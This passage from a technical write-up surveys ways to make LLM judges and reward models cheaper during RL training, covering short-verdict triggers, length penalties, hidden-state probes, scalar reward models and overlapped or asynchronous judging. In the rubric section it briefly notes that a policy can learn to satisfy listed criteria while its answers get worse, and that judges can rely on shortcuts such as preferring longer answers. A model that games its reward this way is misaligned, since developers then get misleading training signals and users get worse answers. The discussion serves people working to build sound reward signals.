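3. Otherwise, the model writes several long traces, and a small scoring model gives each trace a number from 0 to 1.
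4. The answer from the highest-scoring trace is final.

The scoring model learns from traces that people or a stronger model have already rated for quality. Its loss has two parts. The first, the Huber loss, grows with the square of the error for small errors but only in proportion to the error for large ones, so a few bad ratings can't dominate training. The second compares two traces and is zero once the better one scores higher by a set margin. If the margin is 0.2 and the model gives the better trace 0.7 and the other 0.6, this part of the loss is 0.1.

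Xue and colleagues measured the cost with a 14-billion-parameter model on MATH. Operations are in trillions per problem.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Operations | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full E-GRM | 78.4 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Long reasoning on every problem | 75.2 | 23.4 | 3.4 |
| Majority vote instead of the scoring model | 72.8 | 15.9 | 2.2 |
| Neither part | 69.1 | 23.7 | 3.6 |

The trigger saved 33% of the computation and 35% of the time. (The paper's text gives savings of 49% and 62%, but 49% is the increase in computation without the trigger.) The trigger also raised accuracy by 3.2 points, which Xue and colleagues attribute to errors that long reasoning introduces on easy problems. The scoring model raised accuracy more, by 5.6 points, with almost no extra computation.

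The model skipped long reasoning on 58% of the problems, but the saving was only 33%. The five short answers still use some computation, though they add little delay, and the remaining problems are harder and probably need longer traces.

These figures need some caution. The paper also reports 78.4% accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH and for a different test of 500 problems, so at least one of the entries may be a copying error. More importantly, Xue and colleagues measured the model's cost when it was solving problems rather than judging answers. As a judge, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 91.5% on RewardBench, about the same as RM-R1, but the paper doesn't report the cost of those judgments or the accuracy without the trigger.

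The trigger is likely to work less well for pairwise verdicts. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem rarely agree, but a pairwise judge has only two possible verdicts, so even if it guesses at random, at least four of five verdicts agree 37.5% of the time. If a comparison is misleading and each short verdict is right only 20% of the time, at least four of five agree on the wrong verdict in 74% of cases, and the trigger accepts it.

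Position bias is a problem when a judge uses long reasoning only if its five short judgments disagree. A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict all five times, so the long reasoning never runs. A developer can reduce the problem by reversing the order of the answers in two of the five short judgments. The biased judge's verdicts then split three to two, which triggers the long reasoning.

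### Rewarding shorter traces

A reward for correct verdicts is the same whether the trace is 50 tokens long or 2,000. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) makes this point about reasoning models in general. A developer can add a length penalty, but most of the evidence on such penalties comes from models that solve tasks rather than judge answers.

Simple length penalties can destroy a policy's reasoning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports three attempts to control reasoning length. Rewarding the shortest trace reduced the reasoning to zero length. Penalizing traces for missing a target length in either direction shortened the reasoning by 60% but lowered the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The developers then adopted a one-sided penalty, so the policy gains nothing by aiming for a particular length.

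*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that recommends searches to shoppers, concludes that a trace should lose reward only for being longer than the request needs, and that a short trace should gain reward only if its result is good. According to the report, simply rewarding short traces fails because a trace may be short either because the case is obvious or because the model guessed. Setting a target length fails because the model can reach it by repeating itself.

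*FrogNano* (2026), on a coding agent, gives a formula of this kind. A successful attempt of n tokens earns

R = 1 if n ≤ N, and R = 1 − α · ln(n/N) if n > N

where N is the number of free tokens and α sets the strength of the penalty. If N is 500 and α is 0.1, a successful attempt earns 1 at 500 tokens, 0.93 at 1,000 and 0.79 at 4,000. Completed attempts that fail get no length penalty, so the agent isn't discouraged from exploring difficult problems.

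A judge tolerates less of this than a problem solver, because a guess without any reasoning is often right. Suppose that a wrong verdict earns 0 and that the penalty removes a share p of the reward for a right one. Reasoning then pays only if

(1 − p) · accuracy with reasoning > accuracy without reasoning

In the control experiment in *Reward Reasoning Model*, judging with reasoning scored 98.3% on RewardBench's reasoning comparisons, against 90.9% without it. At those scores, reasoning increases the expected reward only if the penalty p is below 7.5%. Over the whole benchmark, the scores were 91.2% and 90.4%, which lowers the limit to 0.9%. Even a weak penalty could therefore teach a judge to stop reasoning about most comparisons. That would save tokens on chat, where reasoning did not help, but the judge would also have to learn which comparisons still need reasoning.

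GRPO can also magnify the length penalty. Suppose all eight verdicts in a group are right, but four get a reward of 1 and four slightly longer ones get 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, so the update depends only on length, however small α is. *FrogNano* avoids this by first dropping groups in which every attempt had the same result, then applying the penalty.

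Other designs penalize length more on easy prompts than on hard ones. Pan and colleagues describe an adaptive penalty that estimates difficulty from the share of correct rollouts. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes another that adjusts the penalty during training as the model's accuracy changes. For a judge, a high share of correct verdicts can also come from a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, and a strong length penalty would reinforce that shortcut.

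*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) penalizes only the tokens that follow the first correct answer in a trace. This lets a model correct its mistakes but discourages it from repeatedly checking a right answer. The method suits pairwise judging poorly, because a judge's first verdict is often right by luck, and the penalty would then apply to all the reasoning that confirms it.

The length-penalty test that most resembles judging comes from *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer a yes-or-no question about stories. The penalty reduced the reward by up to 0.5 in proportion to the response's length, and a response that hit the length limit received no reward. This balanced accuracy and length surprisingly well, although according to the paper, such penalties will probably be harder to tune for long-form writing. One task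 and one small model are limited evidence, so developers who try a length penalty on a judge should start with a very small one and track accuracy on reasoning comparisons separately.

### Probes: a verdict without a trace

When a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state. The language model's weights stay frozen, and it generates no text.

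Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained such probes to check answers against rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question. The judge reads the question, an answer and one criterion, and a linear probe turns the hidden state of the last token into the probability pⱼ that the answer meets criterion j. The reward is the weighted average

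R = Σ wⱼ · pⱼ / Σ wⱼ

GPT-4o supplied the labels. The probe used for policy training learned from 500 answers with 3,766 criterion labels, which cost about $2.43.

Xie and colleagues compared three ways to get a verdict from the same model: having it write the verdict, comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its next word, and using a probe. The table shows each method's agreement with GPT-4o on science questions, measured by the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria, where 1 is perfect.

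| Qwen3 model | Written verdict | "Yes" against "No" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The written verdicts were mostly too generous. In one example, a criterion requires an answer about the energy of stars to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The answer mentions only the fusion of hydrogen into helium. The 1.7-billion-parameter model accepts it, but the probe on the same model does not. Some of the gap exists because the probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels and the other two methods were not. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model to write GPT-4o's verdicts, its score rose to 0.708, still well below the probe's.

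The 1.7-billion-parameter probe and an 8-billion-parameter generative judge then each provided rewards for training the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. GPT-4o scored the results on 100 held-out questions.

| | Probe, 1.7B | Generative judge, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Total judging time | 8,390 s | 89,912 s |
| Length of the training run | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min |
| Policy's score (0.232 before training) | 0.643 | 0.594 |

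The probe needed less than a tenth of the generative judge's judging time, but the training run was only 21% shorter. Judging time is summed over all calls, many of which run in parallel, so 25 hours of judging fit into an 11-hour run. Generating the policy's responses and updating the policy also took as long as before. These figures imply that judging accounted for about 23% of the length of the run with the generative judge, so a judge that took no time would have saved only about 15 minutes more than the probe.

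The generative judge was prompted to output only a single digit, so neither judge wrote any reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show that reasoning traces are unnecessary. The generative judge also had 4.7 times as many parameters as the other judge, which explains much of the difference in time. A judge that reasons for 500 tokens would take even longer but might give better rewards.

The experiment also does not establish that the probe trains a better policy than the generative judge does. The 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap widely (0.573 to 0.708 and 0.523 to 0.662), and GPT-4o both labelled the probe's training data and scored the policies, which favours the probe. In a blind comparison on 100 questions, a human reader preferred the probe-trained policy on 72 and the untrained policy on 6. There was no such comparison with the policy trained by the generative judge.

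Larger probes agreed better with GPT-4o but trained worse policies. The policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter probe scored only 0.506. In eight sampled groups of four answers from late in training, that probe gave every answer a reward above 0.95, and rewards within a group typically differed by 0.0005. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages, so the policy was probably learning from noise. The smaller probe also looked too generous, with an average reward of 0.911 on its sample. Developers using a probe should therefore log the spread of rewards within groups and have a stronger judge score a sample of answers during the run.

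The probe also lost accuracy on unfamiliar material. Its agreement with GPT-4o fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when the test included answers from two other model families. In a separate test on medical rubrics, a probe trained on science scored 0.718, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medicine. All the policy training used one family of models and one set of science questions with ready-made rubrics. Dialogue, long instructions and safety remain untested, and the method needs a rubric for every question.

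### The case for a scalar model

A scalar reward model needs no rubric and works much like a probe, except that training it usually changes the whole language model. Detailed scores from the matched comparison by Liu and colleagues show that whether a developer should replace a scalar model with a generative judge depends on the task.

| Accuracy (%) | Scalar model | Judge, one judgment | Judge, 32 filtered votes |
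|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (PPE) | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| Code (PPE) | 68.8 | 50.1 | 50.8 |
| Following instructions (PPE) | 66.0 | 59.8 | 70.4 |
| Helpfulness, pairs (RMB) | 83.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Harmlessness, pairs (RMB) | 51.0 | 76.1 | 77.4 |

On code, the judge did no better than chance, and voting did not help. On human preferences and helpfulness, even with 32 traces per comparison, the judge was slightly less accurate than a scalar model, which reads the answers once and writes nothing. But the scalar model was close to chance on harmlessness, so using it alone for safety would have been a serious mistake. A developer with both helpfulness and safety prompts could use the scalar model for most prompts and send the safety prompts to the judge.

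The generative judge's overall lead in this experiment (69.9 to 68.6) may also be an error. The scalar model's scores on the four parts of RewardBench average 87.1, but its overall score is listed as 81.7. Another scalar model in the same tables has these two numbers reversed, so two rows have probably been swapped. If 87.1 is right, the scalar model's average over the four benchmarks is 70.0, about the same as the judge's 69.9.

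These models are from 2025, and newer judges reason much better about code. A scalar model also has weaknesses that a benchmark may not reveal, such as a preference for long answers. In the RRC experiments, the scalar model trained a slightly weaker policy than a basic generative judge did, but in less time. It is still the natural baseline, because a more expensive judge is only worth using if it beats the scalar model on the intended task.

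### Judging while the agent is still acting

Some methods reduce the time training spends waiting for the judge but leave the amount of judging unchanged. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The agent's GPUs sit idle while the computer carries out each action. An ordinary judge starts only when the agent has finished the whole task, so training then has to wait for the verdict.

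SeekJudge divides judging into four jobs, all done by one 9-billion-parameter model. Two of them concern single steps, and the judge does them during the idle moments:

- **Condense** compares the screenshots before and after an action and describes the change in a few lines.
- **Ground** works out which button or field the agent clicked.

The other two can run only after the task is over. **Seek** reads the resulting timeline and decides what to check, and **Analyze** answers Seek's questions about single screenshots. Seek then gives the verdict.

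Wan and colleagues timed the training of an 8-billion-parameter agent with and without this overlap. The figures are in seconds per round of interaction. "Overhead" is the time beyond what the agent and the computer need, and most of it is spent waiting for the judge.

| | Total, judging afterwards | Total, overlapped | Overhead, judging afterwards | Overhead, overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 61.0 | 46.6 | 24.1 | 8.1 |
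| Impress (slides) | 55.3 | 48.0 | 20.6 | 9.4 |
| Operating system | 59.2 | 51.8 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| Average | 58.5 | 48.8 | 18.3 | 7.9 |

The overhead fell by 57% and the total by 17%. The overlap shouldn't affect the quality of the rewards, since the judge reads the same screenshots and does the same work. It requires more complicated scheduling, which Wan and colleagues handle on the judge's server, so the training program only has to send each screenshot and action as it appears.

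The condensed timeline also saves computation. For a task with 52 screenshots, SeekJudge's largest single request was about 12,000 tokens, while a judge that reads the screenshots together needed about 80,000.

A policy that writes essays doesn't leave its GPUs idle in this way, but a judge with its own GPUs can still score each answer as soon as it is finished. A judge that plans before reading the answers, as EvalPlanner does, could also write its plan while the policy is writing.

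### Asynchronous judging and stale rewards

With SeekJudge's overlap, the policy still waits for a rollout's reward before updating. A developer can save more time by letting the policy continue with new prompts and updates while the judge works through earlier answers. This is called asynchronous judging, and its drawback is that rewards arrive late. If judging a batch takes 60 seconds and an update takes 20, the policy changes three times before it learns from that batch. The rewards are still correct for the old answers, but the current policy might no longer write those answers.

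GRPO's clipping limits the damage from late rewards if the training program stores each token's original probability. If the probability of a token in a successful answer has risen from 0.10 to 0.15 before the reward arrives, it is already past the usual 20% limit, so the reward doesn't raise it further. Longer delays push more tokens past the limit, so the policy learns less from each batch.

A short delay in rewards probably does little harm, since semi-online DPO worked almost as well as online DPO when the model refreshed its samples every 10 updates. Those experiments don't cover late rewards in GRPO, so a developer would need to test how long a delay is acceptable there.

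Two other problems are easier to avoid. If the judge is also being trained, an old and a new version may score different answers to the same prompt, and the policy would learn from the difference between the two versions. The same version should score all the answers to a prompt. And if the training program drops judgments that take too long, it mostly loses difficult comparisons with long traces, so the policy trains on an easier set of prompts than the developer intended.

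### Writing principles and rubrics once

DeepSeek-GRM generates new principles for every judgment. Liu and colleagues (2025) suggested generating the principles ahead of time and storing them, so the judge only has to generate the critiques. They did not test how much time this saves, but GPT-4o's gains from DeepSeek-GRM's principles suggest that a judge can use principles generated by another model.

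| Accuracy (%) | Difficult chat | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no principles | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, DeepSeek-GRM's principles | 78.1 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, own principles | 78.3 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, GPT-4o's filtered principles | 77.0 | 58.5 |

The reverse exchange worked less well. DeepSeek-GRM scored 1.3 points lower on both tests when it used GPT-4o's principles instead of its own. Stored principles can therefore work, but using another model's principles may reduce accuracy somewhat.

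However, the proposal stores principles for a question together with its answers. The policy keeps writing new answers during training, so those principles would no longer be useful. Only principles that depend on the question alone can be reused throughout the run.

Rubrics of this kind are already in use, for example in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Training used 1,600 questions, 8 per update, so each question came up four times in 800 updates. The policy wrote four answers each time, so each rubric was used to judge 16 answers. The experiment had no version with newly written rubrics, so it doesn't show what reuse saved or lost. If 150 of the 500 tokens in a trace are principles, storing them would cut the judge's output by at most 30%.

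A fixed rubric also makes separate scores easier to compare, because every answer is judged by the same criteria. But nobody can foresee every fault, so a policy may learn to satisfy the listed criteria while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. As the policy improves, more of its answers will also meet all the criteria, and the rewards will stop distinguishing between them. A developer can watch for this by tracking how many groups of answers get nearly equal scores, and rewrite the rubrics for those questions.

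The judge also repeats work when it rereads the same text. Software for running language models can avoid this by storing the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them for every prompt that begins the same way. Wan and colleagues confirmed from their server's logs that, within one judgment, each new request processed only the tokens that were not in the previous one.

To benefit from reuse, a developer should put the shared text first. If a judge checks seven criteria one at a time, the question and answer should come before the criterion, so the judge processes them once instead of seven times. When a judge compares eight answers in pairs, in both orders, each answer comes first in seven prompts and second in another seven. With reuse, the judge processes each answer once as the first answer and seven times as the second, or eight times instead of 14. In the earlier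 example of 512 prompts with 1,000-token answers, the judge processes 33 million tokens instead of 57 million, without changing any verdict.

### Where to start

Before choosing a method, a developer should time a few dozen training steps and record how long the policy writes, how long the judge reads and writes, and how long training waits for the judge. If the wait takes up a share f of the step, making the judge k times as fast shortens the step by at most

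f · (1 − 1/k)

In the run where computing rewards took 65% of each step, a judge twice as fast would cut step time by about a third. If waiting for the judge takes only 10% of the step, the same speedup saves 5%. Faster judging may still be worthwhile to free GPUs, but the run won't finish much sooner.

A reasonable order is to begin with the changes that are easiest to reverse and least likely to affect the rewards:

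1. **Test a scalar model on held-out comparisons from the intended task.** If it matches the judge there, including on safety, keep it. If every question has a rubric, test a probe as well.
2. **If training waits for the judge, overlap the work.** Let the judge start on each finished answer or step, but complete all the rewards before the update.
3. **If reading takes most of the judge's time, put shared text first and reuse it.** This matters most for pairwise judging and for rubrics with many criteria.
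4. **If the number of judgments is the problem, reduce it.** Remove votes that don't improve held-out accuracy, then try a ring or a few anchors instead of all pairs.
5. **If the traces repeat similar criteria, store them for each question.** Compare the stored criteria with newly written ones on a few hundred answers from the current policy.
6. **If the traces are long even on easy comparisons, try short verdicts first.** Reverse the order of the answers in some of them, and check how often the verdicts agree on the wrong answer.
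7. **Train the judge with a length penalty.** This comes late because it means retraining the judge, and a penalty that is too strong can remove the reasoning altogether.
8. **If training still waits, allow late rewards.** Increase the delay gradually and compare the policy's results with those of a short run without delay.

Combining these methods can save less than their separate savings suggest. Five short verdicts before each trace save little if the traces are already only 200 tokens long, and overlapping steps saves less time when the judge is faster because there is less waiting to remove. After each change, the developer should time the steps again and check accuracy on the same held-out comparisons.
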